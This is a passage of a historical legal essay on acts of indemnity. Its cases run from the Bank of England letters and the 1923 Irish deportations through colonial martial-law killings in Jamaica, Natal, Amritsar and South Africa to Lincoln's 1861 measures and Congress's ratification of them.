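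The bill he proposed would indemnify the Bank for the notes it had already issued, ratify those notes as valid, and authorize the Bank in advance to go on exceeding the limit for a fixed time. It protected the Bank but did not mention the ministers who had asked the Bank to break the law. In the debate of 7 December, recorded in Hansard, one member said he did not understand the ministers to have committed any offence, since they had merely written a letter asking the Bank to "violate an Act of Parliament and commit a misdemeanor". He did not doubt that an indemnity was due, but he thought the House was granting it on very slender evidence, little more than the Chancellor's speech and some correspondence.

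In May 1866 the collapse of Overend, Gurney and Company, a large London discount house, set off another panic, and ministers sent a third letter. As in 1847, the Bank stayed within the limit, so it needed no act of indemnity.

These letters gave the Bank no legal power. A minister can promise to introduce a bill, but not that Parliament will pass it. If the officer who breaks into the drug warehouse had a letter from the prime minister offering him an indemnity, he would still be a trespasser, though he would have less to fear and so, presumably, less reason to hesitate.

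Promising an indemnity in advance identified the ministers responsible for the breach before it happened and let them set terms that the Bank had to accept first, such as charging 8 per cent interest. A minister who asks for an indemnity afterwards can explain the breach but can no longer impose such terms. However, the advance promise would have made it very awkward for Parliament to refuse the indemnity in 1857, because the Bank had acted at the government's written request and a refusal would have punished its directors for trusting the government.

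By 1866 the practice was predictable enough to look like an unwritten clause of Peel's act. Parliament could have made it law, with conditions, at any time after 1847, but it did not give the Treasury a standing power to relax the limit until 1928.

### The Indemnity Act 1920

After the First World War, Parliament again granted a general indemnity. The Indemnity Act 1920 barred most lawsuits and prosecutions over things that servants of the Crown had done during the war, in good faith and for the defence of the realm or some other public purpose. It still allowed some claims, including certain claims for breach of contract.

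The good-faith clause was weaker than it sounds. In a later debate reported by The Spectator (1923), the minister Lord Robert Cecil explained that an official had a complete defence if he had acted on a government department's orders. Once he showed this, the law assumed his good faith. This helped junior officers, who may have had no idea why they were seizing a building, but it disadvantaged the owner if somebody in the department had a bad motive.

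Unlike the acts of 1801 and 1818, this one provided for payment. Owners whose ships or other property the government had taken could apply to a special tribunal, which assessed compensation under rules in the act. Much of the argument over the bill concerned those rules, because in May 1920 the House of Lords had held that the Crown owed compensation to a London hotel for occupying its building. Critics did not want Parliament to give claimants less than they might have won in court.

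### The deportations of 1923

William Bridgeman, the Home Secretary in 1923, believed that he had legal power to send Purcell and the others to Dublin. Regulation 14B, a wartime-style regulation, allowed him to intern people he suspected of acting against order in Ireland. Lord Salisbury told the peers on 4 June that nobody could have questioned its use before 6 December 1922 (Hansard, 1923). The Irish Free State came into being that day and took over the prisons to which Bridgeman later sent his prisoners. The Attorney-General advised that the power had survived, and three judges agreed, but the Court of Appeal held that the internment in Ireland was illegal.

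A prisoner's application for habeas corpus exposed the illegality, and the minister, Bridgeman, defended his conduct until he lost. He then took full responsibility. He asked the Commons not to blame the Attorney-General and hoped that his subordinates would not suffer, whatever members decided about him. He also said that he had considered the chance of a habeas corpus case beforehand, and had weighed "a risk personal to myself", the possible loss of his property and career, against a danger to hundreds of lives.

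The House could hardly test that claim. Some of the deportees were awaiting trial, so members stopped Bridgeman from quoting his evidence in case it prejudiced a jury. Ramsay MacDonald, the Labour leader, asked why Bridgeman had said hundreds of lives rather than thousands or millions, and moved to reject the bill. In the Lords, Lord Parmoor pointed out that some cases looked very slight. A magistrate had since discharged one man who had spent eight weeks in a Dublin prison, and a man from Birmingham had been fined £5.

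MacDonald lost, but the bill changed considerably in a week. At first the government offered the deportees only their expenses and "direct loss". MacDonald asked what would happen to a man who spent seven weeks in prison and then twenty out of work, or to one who had lost no money but whose neighbours now took him for a conspirator. The Hokitika Guardian (1923) reported that Cecil then pledged that the deportees would get what an ordinary court would have given them, and that one group of Liberals agreed to support the bill on that basis. By the time the bill reached the Lords, it provided for special tribunals that would award compensation on common-law principles.

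Salisbury argued that tribunals would be cheaper and more consistent than the courts. Parmoor replied that the deportees were losing their right to a jury, and that juries often awarded more than a claimant's measurable loss when an official had taken away his liberty. He recalled a man who won £300 for six hours of false imprisonment, even though he had been given beefsteak and beer. That case was *Huckle v Money* (1763), brought against one of Lord Halifax's messengers. Somebody like Purcell could receive much less from a tribunal than from a jury, though a member recalled in 1944 that the government had ended up paying "fairly large sums".

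The opposition also narrowed the bill's scope. Two former prime ministers, H. H. Asquith and David Lloyd George, said the draft could apply to any of 84 regulations and to future acts as well as past ones, according to Papers Past's *The Indemnity Bill*. Cecil conceded that the wording went further than the government intended and moved an amendment to confine the bill to regulation 14B.

They had less success over good faith. Asquith said that earlier indemnities had always required it, and Parmoor mentioned allegations that officials had taken deportees' property and that informers had acted from malice. The government feared that anyone could start a lawsuit merely by alleging bad faith. Salisbury thought an explicit requirement unnecessary, because the bill covered only acts done under the regulation, which did not protect malice. But Parmoor was right to want the requirement in writing,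 because the bill barred any legal proceeding "whatsoever", and a deportee whose watch had disappeared should not have had to depend on a minister's interpretation of it.

Viscount Grey, who led the opposition in the Lords, supported the bill and proposed that the House also pass a resolution affirming that the executive must not arrest people without bringing them to trial unless Parliament has specially authorized it beforehand. Ministers accepted this. The resolution served roughly the same purpose for the deportations as the preamble of 1766 had for the embargo, although a resolution of one House is not law.

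These changes are good evidence for Dicey's view that an indemnity's terms can restrain officials. The Conservatives had a majority and could probably have forced through their first draft, which Lord Haldane described as "simply a blotting out of the consequences". Public argument got the deportees a proper claim to compensation. They were also lucky that a court had already ruled in their favour and that the opposition parties were eager to help.

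### Herbert Morrison's fire regulations

In 1941, after the heavy bombing of British cities, Parliament let the Home Secretary make regulations for a National Fire Service. He had to lay them before Parliament "as soon as may be", so that either House could annul them within 28 sitting days. He made the first regulations in August 1941 but did not lay them, or the many amendments that followed, until July 1944.

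Herbert Morrison, the Home Secretary, admitted in the debate of 1 August in Hansard (1944) that each official had assumed somebody else was doing the task. One of them noticed the mistake while the department was consolidating the regulations, and Morrison went to the House the day after he received the final report on it. The Attorney-General added that the department had sent copies to the Commons library and to the office that hands papers out to members, but not to the office that counted for this purpose.

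The bill indemnified Morrison for failing in his duty and treated the regulations as if he had properly laid them before Parliament. Its second part protected everybody else. Firemen had faced discipline under these rules, and police or fire officers might have faced lawsuits if the rules were void. Morrison said that after the bill passed, "No action can be brought against anybody". He offered no compensation because he thought nobody had suffered an injustice. If he had laid the regulations on time, Parliament would have let them stand and the same things would have happened. This reasoning resembles Samuel Dana's 1807 test of what Congress would have authorized if it had been sitting.

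Nobody opposed the bill outright. Reginald Manningham-Buller doubted that it was needed, since the 1941 act did not say that regulations not laid before Parliament were void, and the Attorney-General partly agreed. Others replied that Morrison had disobeyed Parliament and ought to ask its pardon, whether or not a court would have objected. Denis Pritt, a barrister, made the better objection that even if the House now annulled one of the regulations, that regulation would still have been wrongly in force for three years. The government would not annul regulations retrospectively because of the legal tangle that would follow.

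The mood was friendly, and one member complained that nobody had ever been so popular for making a mistake. Another hoped that Morrison would now show the same mercy to firemen who broke his rules by accident. The joke had a serious point, because Parliament had forgiven the minister but left the firemen's punishments in place.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate breaches

Chatham and Morrison both received an indemnity, but Chatham had broken the law deliberately and Morrison by mistake. In Morrison's case, the House wanted to know how the mistake had happened, whether it had hurt anyone and how he would prevent another. It did not have to decide whether breaking the law had been necessary. That is the main issue after a deliberate breach, and it is much harder to judge, especially when the evidence is secret.

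Grey told the Lords that indemnity was for officers who had acted in good faith and on proper legal advice, and that penalties would be just for those who had "deliberately or by culpable negligence violated the Constitution". Dicey, by contrast, expected ministers in a grave emergency to break the law knowingly and ask for protection afterwards. The precedents support Dicey's view. In 1857, for example, everyone understood that the Bank had exceeded its limit deliberately.

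Under Grey's rule, no minister could plan to break the law and count on an indemnity. But the rule would also reward a minister for finding a lawyer who approves his plan, because he could act on doubtful advice and later call the result a mistake. A minister who admitted from the start that he had no legal power would get nothing. Bridgeman's case fell between these two. He had taken legal advice and believed it, but he had also foreseen a challenge in the courts, and he told the House that he had been "stretching a point" to help the Irish government.

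| Case | Mistake or deliberate? | Who brought the breach to light? | Who gained protection? | Compensation for those harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain embargo, 1766 | Deliberate | The embargo was public; opponents pressed ministers to admit its illegality | Ministers and officers | No right to sue |
| Treason arrests, 1801 and 1818 | Mixed; officials did not have to say | Nobody, case by case | Everyone who ordered or made the arrests | None |
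| Bank letters, 1847 and 1866 | Breach promised an indemnity but never happened | Ministers, in advance | Nobody needed it | Not needed |
| Bank letter, 1857 | Deliberate, with an indemnity promised in advance | Ministers | The Bank | None |
| Indemnity Act 1920 | Mixed | Partly the courts | Crown servants acting in good faith | Yes, for some losses, through a tribunal |
| Irish deportations, 1923 | Officially a mistake, though the minister knew the risk | A prisoner and the Court of Appeal | The Home Secretary and those under him | Yes, through a tribunal |
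| Fire regulations, 1944 | Mistake | The Home Secretary | The Home Secretary and everyone who had applied the rules | None |

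## What happened when indemnity covered killings under martial law?

The Irish deportees of 1923 got proper compensation because opposition parties in the Commons took up their cause. In Britain's colonies, and later in South Africa, most of the people officials shot or flogged during a disturbance had no vote. The legislature that passed the indemnity usually answered to a white minority that believed the officials had saved it.

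### Jamaica in 1865

Slavery had ended in Jamaica in the 1830s, but planters still controlled its elected Assembly. According to Frost, in *Phillips v Eyre*, only 1,903 of the island's 436,807 people were qualified to vote in 1864. A long drought had cut the sugar crop and wages, and food had become much more expensive. On 11 October 1865 followers of Paul Bogle, a black preacher, burned the courthouse at Morant Bay in the east of the island. Eighteen people died, including the governor's local representative.

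Two days later the governor, Edward Eyre, proclaimed martial law over the surrounding county, though not over the city of Kingston. Martial law lasted a month. Handford, in *Edward John Eyre and the Conflict of Laws*, puts the toll at 439 people killed, some 600 flogged and about 1,000 houses burnt. Soldiers shot sick and disabled men in their homes. Gordon Ramsay, the police inspector who oversaw martial law at Morant Bay, hanged a prisoner without trial for shaking his fist after nearly fifty lashes. The rebels hardly fought back. The Colonial Secretary, Edward Cardwell, wrote to Eyre that there seemed to have been no resistance "even to the smallest bodies of troops."

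Eyre blamed the rising on George William Gordon, a member of the Assembly and his fiercest political opponent. He had Gordon arrested in Kingston, where martial law did not apply, and shipped to Morant Bay. Three junior officers there tried him for treason in six hours, relying on written statements from people Gordon could not question. Eyre approved the death sentence, and Gordon was hanged on 23 October. General Wilkinson had also moved prisoners away from the local courts in 1806, but he did not execute them.

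The Assembly received notice of an indemnity bill on 7 November and passed it within three days. Eyre signed it on the 10th, while martial law was still in force. Under Lucius Wilmerding's rule, a legislature should investigate before it approves, but the Assembly investigated nothing. It was in no state to judge the governor. Eyre had written privately that he should strike "whilst the iron is hot", because everybody was frightened and looking to him for everything. He soon persuaded the Assembly to abolish itself.

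The act covered whatever the civil and military authorities had done during martial law to suppress the rising, "within or beyond the proclaimed districts". The word "beyond" covered Gordon's arrest in Kingston, which was outside those districts. People who had acted without the governor's authority were protected only if they had acted in good faith, but the courts had to accept the governor's certificate as conclusive proof that they had. Eyre, the governor, could therefore decide which of them were protected, although he had more to fear from a lawsuit than anyone.

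The British government let the act stand but sent out a royal commission, which heard 730 witnesses. The commissioners praised Eyre's "skill, promptitude and vigour" in stopping the rebellion, but found that he had kept martial law going too long, that the floggings had been reckless and that the burning of houses was "wanton and cruel". The government dismissed him. A second commission valued the damage to people who had taken no part in the rising at £2,426. The Colonial Office made Jamaica pay this sum, partly from the victims' own taxes.

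### Could an English court still punish Eyre?

The philosopher John Stuart Mill and other members of a private group, the Jamaica Committee, tried to have Eyre and two of his officers convicted in England. Eyre asked the government whether the Jamaican act would protect him there. On 2 February 1867 the Law Officers, its legal advisers, replied that the act would bar prosecutions and lawsuits, but added that they "should have been glad" if a British statute had settled the matter. Keith, in *Responsible government in the Dominions*, disagreed about prosecutions. British statutes allowed English courts to try a governor for crimes committed abroad, and he thought no colonial act could override them.

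No court decided who was right. Magistrates refused to send some of the cases forward, and grand juries, which decided whether there was enough evidence for a trial, rejected the rest. One grand jury did so after the Lord Chief Justice, Sir Alexander Cockburn, told it that martial law did not allow officers to try and execute civilians as they had in Jamaica. Grand juries gave no reasons, but Eyre may have escaped prison because respectable Englishmen sympathised with him. If so, he would have escaped it without any indemnity.

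That left a civil claim by Alexander Phillips, a black Jamaican of independent means. Eyre's men arrested him at home on 24 October 1865 and took him in irons to Morant Bay, where, he said, they flogged him on 4 November. Handford says they released him without trial, while Frost says a civilian court later tried and acquitted him. Phillips sued Eyre in London for assault and false imprisonment, and Eyre pleaded the act of indemnity.

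When the Court of Queen's Bench decided the case in January 1869, Cockburn said that every such statute "involves a manifest violation of justice", because the individuals harmed by acts done for the community bear the loss. He nevertheless ruled for Eyre. Phillips appealed, and Mr Justice Willes gave the appeal court's judgment in *Phillips v Eyre* on 23 June 1870.

Willes reasoned that a governor facing a rebellion may have no time to ask for special powers, and may have to use those that the legislature "would assuredly have confided to him" had it foreseen the emergency. Since the legislature could have authorized his acts beforehand, it could ratify them afterwards, as in *Mattingly*.

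Phillips argued that the act was void because it conflicted with English law. Willes replied that a colonial act was void only if it conflicted with a British statute that applied to the colony, and he found no such conflict. Phillips also objected that Eyre had signed a law for his own benefit. Willes said that the rule against judging one's own case did not apply to legislation, and that the governor was no more a party to the act than the Assembly or, "in legal theory, every inhabitant of the island represented therein." On the unfairness of taking away a right to sue after the event, Willes conceded that retrospective laws were of questionable policy, but thought the local legislature should judge whether the circumstances justified one.

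Willes still had to explain why an act passed in Jamaica should bind a court in London. He held that someone suing in England over a wrong committed abroad had to meet two conditions. The conduct must be something he could have sued over if it had happened in England, and the local law must not have justified it. Phillips met the first condition but failed the second, because the Jamaican act had declared the measures against the rebellion lawful. Willes reasoned that the right to sue comes from the law of the place where the wrong occurs, so the legislature there can extinguish it. Otherwise an English court could disregard an amnesty that a foreign country had passed to end a civil war. On this reasoning, Phillips had a valid claim from the flogging until Eyre signed the act six days later.

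The reasoning is coherent as law, but it depends heavily on the phrase "in legal theory". If a legislature represents the people an official has injured, its belief that it would have authorized his conduct is some evidence that the conduct was reasonable. The Jamaican Assembly would very probably have authorized Eyre to flog Phillips, but that shows only what planters were willing to do to other people. No jury decided whether the flogging was an honest attempt to end a rebellion, because Phillips had challenged Eyre's defence on points of law and the judges therefore took the facts as Eyre stated them.

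### Good faith as a fact and as a fiction

After Jamaica, the wording of an indemnity mattered even more, because judges had made clear that they would apply whatever the colony passed. An indemnity limited to acts done in good faith can leave a victim some remedy. Keith argues that an ordinary indemnity does not cover private malice, citing the Irish case of *Wright v Fitzgerald* (1799), in which a sheriff had to pay damages for flogging a man during the 1798 rebellion. In 1867 the Colonial Office refused to approve a New Zealand act that protected everything done to suppress a Maori rising, with no requirement of good faith, although it had let Eyre's act through the year before.

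The British colonies of the Cape and Natal, in southern Africa, passed indemnity acts after the Boer War of 1899 to 1902. According to Keith, the drafters were careful to protect only officers who had acted in good faith, and he did not think the acts had shielded any serious abuse. Both sides in the war were largely white, and many of the Cape's Dutch-speaking voters sympathised with the Boers, so the legislators had reason to care how soldiers had treated civilians.

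Four years later Natal, where almost no Africans could vote, put down a Zulu rebellion against a new poll tax. Its indemnity act of 1906 provided that everything done by military and civil officials "should have been deemed to have been done in good faith". Private citizens were held to a stricter test. Critics in England and South Africa called the act a bad departure from precedent. Because the act left no way to contest an official's good faith, a Zulu who could prove that an officer had burned his house out of spite would still lose his case.

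The government of Natal also refused to end martial law until the indemnity act had received royal assent. Keith explains that the civil courts would not interfere with the army's conduct during a war but could hear claims about it afterwards, so ending martial law first would have left a gap in which people could sue. The prospect of an indemnity therefore gave the government a reason to keep the colony under military rule for longer than the fighting required. When one litigant later tried to reopen the matter before the Privy Council, the Council made him pay the Attorney-General's costs to mark its disapproval.

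### Amritsar in 1919

In the spring of 1919, protests against British rule spread through the Punjab, a province of northern India. Rioters in Amritsar killed several Europeans. On 13 April, General Reginald Dyer led fifty soldiers to the Jallianwala Bagh, an enclosed ground in the city where a crowd had gathered. On his orders, they fired about 1,650 rounds into the crowd. British officials counted 379 dead, and Indian estimates were much higher. Elsewhere in the province, officials flogged people in public, and airmen bombed the town of Gujranwala.

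The government protected its officials before any inquiry had established what they had done. Dhillon (2024), in *Imperial Violence, Law, and Compensation in the Age of Empire, 1919–1922*, reports that the viceroy, Lord Chelmsford, would accept an inquiry only if London guaranteed that nobody could take his officials to court. The India Office agreed, saying that this would stop "malicious persons" from suing. The Imperial Legislative Council, where government officials held a majority, then passed the Indemnity Act 1919. The Act covered acts done to maintain or restore order between 30 March and 26 August, including the shooting Dyer ordered in Amritsar before martial law was proclaimed there.

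On paper, this act was better than Natal's because it protected an official only if he had acted in good faith and reasonably believed his action necessary. But courts had to presume both unless the claimant proved otherwise. Dyer's own evidence might have helped a claimant do that. He told the inquiry that he had been afraid the crowd would laugh at him if he did not fire, and even its European members, who defended most of what officials had done, concluded that he had committed "a grave error". Indian politicians still preferred to seek compensation through the legislature, because they expected little from a good-faith clause applied by courts that Europeans ran.

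Dhillon writes mainly about compensation. Officials compensated Europeans under a police law that let them charge the cost to the residents of a disturbed area, and they paid an average of ₹68,617 for each death. For Indians they used an accounting rule that capped each payment at ₹500, and the average for a death was ₹346. They made these payments quietly to avoid attracting more claims. Indian members of the new legislatures forced the government to publish the figures, which caused an outcry, and in 1921 the Punjab government appointed a committee to assess claims on the scale used for Europeans. Claimants had to travel to one of three cities with medical evidence and let officials examine their injuries.

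In July 1922 the government paid ₹226,000 in compensation for more than 700 Indians, less than half the amount that about a dozen Europeans had received. The money came from fines and taxes on the people of the Punjab, much as Jamaica's taxpayers had paid for the damage there.

### Sharpeville and Soweto

On 21 March 1960, police at Sharpeville, South Africa, killed 69 people when they fired on a crowd protesting against the pass laws, which controlled where black people could live and work. In September, victims and relatives served 224 claims totalling about £400,000 on the Minister of Justice. South Africa's Parliament, for which no black African could vote, cancelled the claims with the Indemnity Act of 1961. The Act barred civil and criminal proceedings against the government, the police, the army and anyone acting under their authority for things done between 21 March 1960 and 5 July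 1961. The government set up a committee to recommend voluntary payments, but few claimants received anything.

On 16 June 1976 police in Soweto opened fire on school pupils who were protesting against compulsory lessons in Afrikaans. The unrest spread, and hundreds of people died over the following months. The Indemnity Act of 1977 covered the period from that day to 16 March 1977, and its drafters reused long stretches of the 1961 text. Both acts required good faith and seem to have presumed it until a claimant proved otherwise. The period each act covered ended about a week after the act received assent. During that week the indemnity was not purely retrospective, because a policeman could know before he acted that the law would protect him.

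### Would officers have acted without protection?

Defenders of these acts said that without them nobody would take the steps needed to stop a massacre. In January 1867 the *Law Times*, which Handford quotes, argued that if Eyre had held back and the rebels had killed the settlers, "the whole country would have called for his trial and execution." It asked how any future governor could do his duty with confidence when people now wanted to try Eyre for succeeding.

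Willes made this argument more carefully. He pointed out that a governor who acts quickly may end the danger so early that it looks trivial afterwards. To justify himself in court, he may need evidence that he cannot disclose without harming the public interest, and lawsuits can ruin him even if he wins them all. Eyre's case supports this last point. Keith notes that Eyre's legal costs were very heavy despite the indemnity, and that a committee of supporters had to pay them.

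These are good reasons to protect a governor who makes an honest mistake in the first days of a rising. They are much weaker as a defence of Phillips's flogging, which took place more than three weeks after the riot and five days after Eyre proclaimed an amnesty for most of the rebels. They do not justify Ramsay's hanging of a prisoner at all. An act limited to the period of real danger, with compensation from the treasury, would have met nearly all of the defenders' concerns.

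It is also doubtful that officers needed the protection to act. Eyre proclaimed martial law within two days of the riot, when no indemnity existed, and Dyer said that he took thirty seconds to decide to fire. They may have acted so readily because they knew that indemnities were customary, but such a custom could also make officers slower to stop shooting.

### Did one indemnity lead officials to expect the next?

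By 1870 officials had good reason to expect an indemnity. Willes had said that a governor could properly act "trusting" that Parliament would ratify what he had honestly done, and had mentioned English examples going back to the fourteenth century. South African police in 1976 had a more recent example, since their own government had cancelled the Sharpeville claims fifteen years before. Officials also thought one decision would affect the next. The Government of India objected to paying the Punjab victims generously because it would set "a very bad precedent" for later occasions when troops had to fire. If officials believed that having to pay compensation would make troops hesitate, they should also have believed that an indemnity without compensation would make troops less hesitant.

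None of this proves that anyone fired because he expected to be indemnified. Dyer gave other reasons, and the Punjab government maintained, citing Dicey among others, that its officers could lawfully use whatever force was necessary to restore order. An officer who believes he is acting legally does not need to count on an indemnity. Eyre seems to have expected congratulations and was astonished when London suspended him. Natal's record also does not fit that explanation well, because the most recent indemnity its officials had seen before the suppression of the Zulu rebellion, in 1902, was one of the narrow ones.

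The killings and the indemnities could also have had a common cause. *The empire of violence*, a dissertation on India and Ireland after the First World War, argues that violent repression was essential to British rule. The historian Caroline Elkins, whose work The Nation discusses in *The British Empire’s Worldwide Devastation*, argues that British governments persistently misused law to make such force look just. Pearce (2025), in *How have the emergency laws of colonial India impacted the emergency law*, calls India a "laboratory" for emergency law, whose methods later spread to Britain. If these accounts are right, a government that depended on force would have shot protesters and protected the men who did it whether or not anyone remembered the previous indemnity. South Africa's white government also depended on force.

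The common cause probably explains more of the first shootings, which officers ordered in fear or anger and with little time to think about lawsuits. The expectation of indemnity better explains what officials did later, when they had time to take legal advice. The clearest evidence comes from Natal, where the government seems to have kept martial law in force specifically to wait for its indemnity.

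## What did Lincoln ask Congress to approve in 1861, and what did its approval change in law?

Governor Eyre signed his own indemnity while soldiers were still enforcing martial law. Abraham Lincoln, by contrast, had to ask Congress, which could refuse him even though his own party controlled it. He told Congress that some of his measures might have been illegal. In August 1861 it approved some of them but avoided taking a position on his suspension of habeas corpus, and it did not protect the officers who had made arrests until 1863. In 1907, courts were still deciding what legal effect approval after the fact had.

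### Eighty days without Congress

Confederate forces took Fort Sumter, a federal fort in the harbour of Charleston, South Carolina, in mid-April 1861, while Congress was not sitting. On 15 April Lincoln called out 75,000 militia, the states' part-time soldiers, and summoned Congress to meet on 4 July, eighty days later. Currie (2006), in *The Civil War Congress*, mentions innocent reasons for the delay, which were that some members lived far away and some states had not yet elected theirs. He also quotes the legal scholar Daniel Farber's observation that the delay "gave Lincoln more time to control war policy". Lincoln did not follow Lucius Wilmerding's rule that an officer must report immediately.

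Lincoln had firm legal authority to call out the militia. An act of 1795 let the president use the militia to suppress insurrections and execute the laws, and an act of 1807 let him use the army and navy for the same purposes. His authority to blockade Southern ports, which he did on 19 April and extended on 27 April, was more doubtful. Neither act mentioned blockades, and critics said that a blockade was an act of war and that only Congress could begin a war.

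Also on 19 April, a pro-Southern mob in Baltimore fought Union soldiers on their way to defend Washington. Eight days later, according to *The Perils of Executive Power*, Lincoln secretly authorized the Union commander, General Winfield Scott, to suspend habeas corpus along the military line between Philadelphia and Washington. No statute gave the president this power. The Constitution allows suspension when "in cases of rebellion or invasion the public safety may require it", but it does not name the branch that may order it.

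On 3 May Lincoln called for 42,034 volunteers to serve for up to three years. He also added 22,714 men to the regular army and 18,000 seamen to the navy. The volunteers arguably counted as militia, and a congressional committee soon took that view. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies and provide a navy, so Lincoln had no authority to enlarge the regular forces.

Lincoln also spent money that Congress had not appropriated. In the spring of 1861 he had the Treasury advance $2 million to private citizens to buy military supplies, because he thought the government departments were full of disloyal officials. Congress learned of this more than a year after the war began. In April 1862 the House censured Simon Cameron, the former Secretary of War, for giving a private citizen control of large sums of public money. Lincoln then took responsibility in a special message,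 conceding that some of his steps were "without any authority of law" but arguing that they had helped save the government.

The suspension of habeas corpus was the first of Lincoln's measures to come before a judge. On 25 May soldiers arrested John Merryman at his home in Maryland on suspicion of treason and took him to Fort McHenry. In *Ex parte Merryman*, Chief Justice Taney, who had upheld the award against Lieutenant-Colonel Mitchell a decade earlier, held that only Congress could suspend the privilege. He noted that the suspension clause is in the Constitution's article on Congress, among limits on legislative power, and that in England only Parliament could suspend the writ. Lincoln's supporters later replied that some clauses in the same list also bind the president, and that the drafters had first put the suspension clause in the article on the courts. Currie does not think the text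 settles the matter, but he reports that the historian James G. Randall, in 1926, found the weight of opinion on Taney's side.

| Measure | Date in 1861 | Authority at the time | Did the act of 6 August cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 militia | 15 April | Act of 1795 | Yes, though it needed no approval |
| Blockade | 19 and 27 April | Disputed | Yes, according to the Supreme Court |
| Suspension of habeas corpus | From 27 April | No statute; Lincoln claimed a constitutional power | Disputed; the senator who explained the act said no |
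| 42,034 volunteers | 3 May | Arguable, if they were militia | Yes |
| Larger regular army and navy | 3 May | None | Yes |
| $2 million advanced to private citizens | Spring | None | Congress did not know about it |

### What Lincoln conceded and what he denied

In his *July 4th Message to Congress*, Lincoln said the militia call and the blockade were "believed to be strictly legal." He was less sure about calling for volunteers and enlarging the army and navy. He took these measures, "whether strictly legal or not," because the public seemed to demand them and they seemed necessary, "trusting then, as now, that Congress would readily ratify them." He said he believed he had done nothing "beyond the constitutional competency of Congress."

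That addition matters legally because Lincoln was saying that if he had taken anyone's power, it was the power of Congress, which could therefore ratify the measures. He left it to Congress to decide whether he had broken the law. He also said plainly that he had acted expecting approval. Few officials have admitted this, and it is direct evidence that expecting approval can encourage a president to act, though he would probably have raised the troops anyway with the capital in danger.

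Lincoln defended his suspension of habeas corpus differently. He answered his critics' complaint that a man sworn to see the laws faithfully executed should not break them himself by asking, "Are all the laws but one to go unexecuted", and the government go to pieces, to save that one? People often quote this question as his defence, and it closely resembles Jefferson's letter to Colvin, but it was only his fallback argument. He immediately denied that he had faced this choice, writing, "It was not believed that any law was violated." He argued that the Constitution permitted suspension in a rebellion, that there was a rebellion, and that the framers could not have meant the danger to run its course until Congress assembled, especially since rebels might prevent it from assembling.

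Lincoln admitted that he might have acted illegally in raising the troops and asked Congress to ratify what he had done, but he claimed his own power to make the arrests and asked for nothing. He left it to the "better judgment of Congress" whether to legislate on the subject. If Congress had refused to ratify the enlarged army, the new regiments would have had no clear legal basis, but if it had refused to endorse the suspension of habeas corpus, Lincoln could have replied that he did not need its endorsement. He had extended the suspension to New York two days before he sent Congress the message, and in October he extended it to Bangor, Maine.

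Lincoln's argument from urgency is strong for April, when members of Congress were scattered and rioters were attacking troops on their way to the capital. It is much weaker for July, when Congress was in session and could have suspended the writ of habeas corpus itself. Even Locke, who gave the executive wide discretion, expected the legislature, once it could meet, to deal with matters the law did not cover.

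The rest of the message reads more like an official submitting to judgment. Lincoln closed *Message to Congress in Special Session* by saying that he had done what he thought was his duty and that Congress would now perform its own, "according to your own judgment". He promised that the executive would supply anything missing from its reports, but he did not mention the $2 million. His distrust of the departments explains why he used private buyers in the spring, but it hardly explains why he didn't tell Congress about the money in July.

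### The resolution that stalled

On 10 July the Senate took up a joint resolution that listed six of Lincoln's acts: the militia call, the two blockade proclamations, the increase in the forces, and the suspensions of habeas corpus in the north-east and in Florida. The resolution declared them all "in all respects legal and valid", as if Congress had expressly authorized them beforehand. The American Annual Cyclopaedia's *Congress of the United States, 1861* prints the text and much of the debate.

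Senator John Breckinridge of Kentucky objected that Congress could no more validate the president's breach of the Constitution than the president could validate a breach by Congress. If a bare majority could do this, he said, it could amend the Constitution by resolution. Currie replies that ratification had a long history in the law of agency and that nothing prevented a government from using it. Breckinridge would have been right about a power that the Constitution denies to everyone, but the power to raise an army belonged to Congress, so Congress was approving the use of its own power.

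Some of Lincoln's supporters made more trouble for the resolution than his opponents did. John Sherman of Ohio, a Republican, thought the militia call and the blockade were legal. He thought the suspensions and the larger regular army were illegal but approved of them, saying of Lincoln, "He did precisely what I would have done". He would not vote for the resolution because that meant declaring under oath that illegal acts were legal. Lyman Trumbull of Illinois was willing to excuse everything Lincoln had done, but he doubted that a declaration could make an illegal act legal, and he first wanted to pass a bill giving the president powers for the future. Lot Morrill of Maine thought the acts were already valid and needed no resolution.

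Milton Latham of California supported some of Lincoln's measures and opposed others. He approved the blockade and said he would have voted to impeach Lincoln if Lincoln had not used such powers. He accepted the suspension of habeas corpus in Florida, a state in open rebellion, but rejected it in Maryland, where nobody had shown that the judges were disloyal. He also thought volunteers could have done the work of the additional regulars. Under Wilmerding's rule, a legislature should distinguish between measures in this way, but senators could not do so in a single vote on six acts.

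Timothy Howe of Wisconsin tried to meet Sherman's difficulty by arguing that the resolution did not describe the acts as lawful when Lincoln did them, but would only give them the same validity as lawful ones. The wording supported both readings, because it would have "declared" the acts legal but also treated them "as if" Congress had authorized them. The British Parliament had avoided this problem in 1766 by stating that the grain embargo was illegal but necessary and then protecting those responsible, and Sherman could have voted for a statute like that in good conscience.

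On 2 August the Senate voted 28 to 11 to resume debate on the resolution, then voted 23 to 17 against sending it to a committee. On 6 August it took up the resolution again but laid it aside for other business, and it never voted on whether to pass it.

### The act of 6 August

On the next to last day of the session, Lincoln's supporters instead added a section to a bill that raised soldiers' pay, and both Houses passed it with little further debate. William Pitt Fessenden of Maine assured doubtful colleagues that the new wording "avoids all questions with regard to the habeas corpus and other matters".

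The section covered all the president's acts, proclamations and orders after 4 March 1861 "respecting the army and navy of the United States" and those relating to the militia or volunteers. Congress approved these and "in all respects legalized and made [them] valid", as if it had expressly authorized them in advance. The change from "declared to be" legal to "legalized and made valid" probably helped senators like Sherman, who could now vote to change an act's legal status without saying what it had been before. But the section dropped the list, and as with the 1807 appropriation for Jefferson's munitions, a later reader cannot learn from the text what the president had done or why anyone had doubted its legality.

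Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Habeas Corpus* says that Congress ratified Lincoln's actions "in all respects". In the act, those words describe how fully Congress validated the orders it covered, which were military ones. One can still argue that the suspension was among them, since Lincoln addressed it to the commanding general, which made it in a sense an order respecting the army. Senator Grimes also told a correspondent that the section ratified every act that needed or was capable of ratification. Fessenden's assurance is better evidence, because he gave it on the floor to win votes. Congress also returned to habeas corpus in 1863, which it would hardly have needed to do if it had settled the matter in 1861.

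The August act protected officials and also created rights. War Department orders of May 1861 promised $100 to each volunteer on his honourable discharge. A private in the 15th Massachusetts joined that July and left with a disability in January 1863. The government refused to pay him because a statute of 22 July 1861 gave the bounty only to men who served for two years or until the war ended. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the August act had legalized the May orders without exception, so the private had the same claim as if an earlier statute had promised him the money.

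### Protecting the officers

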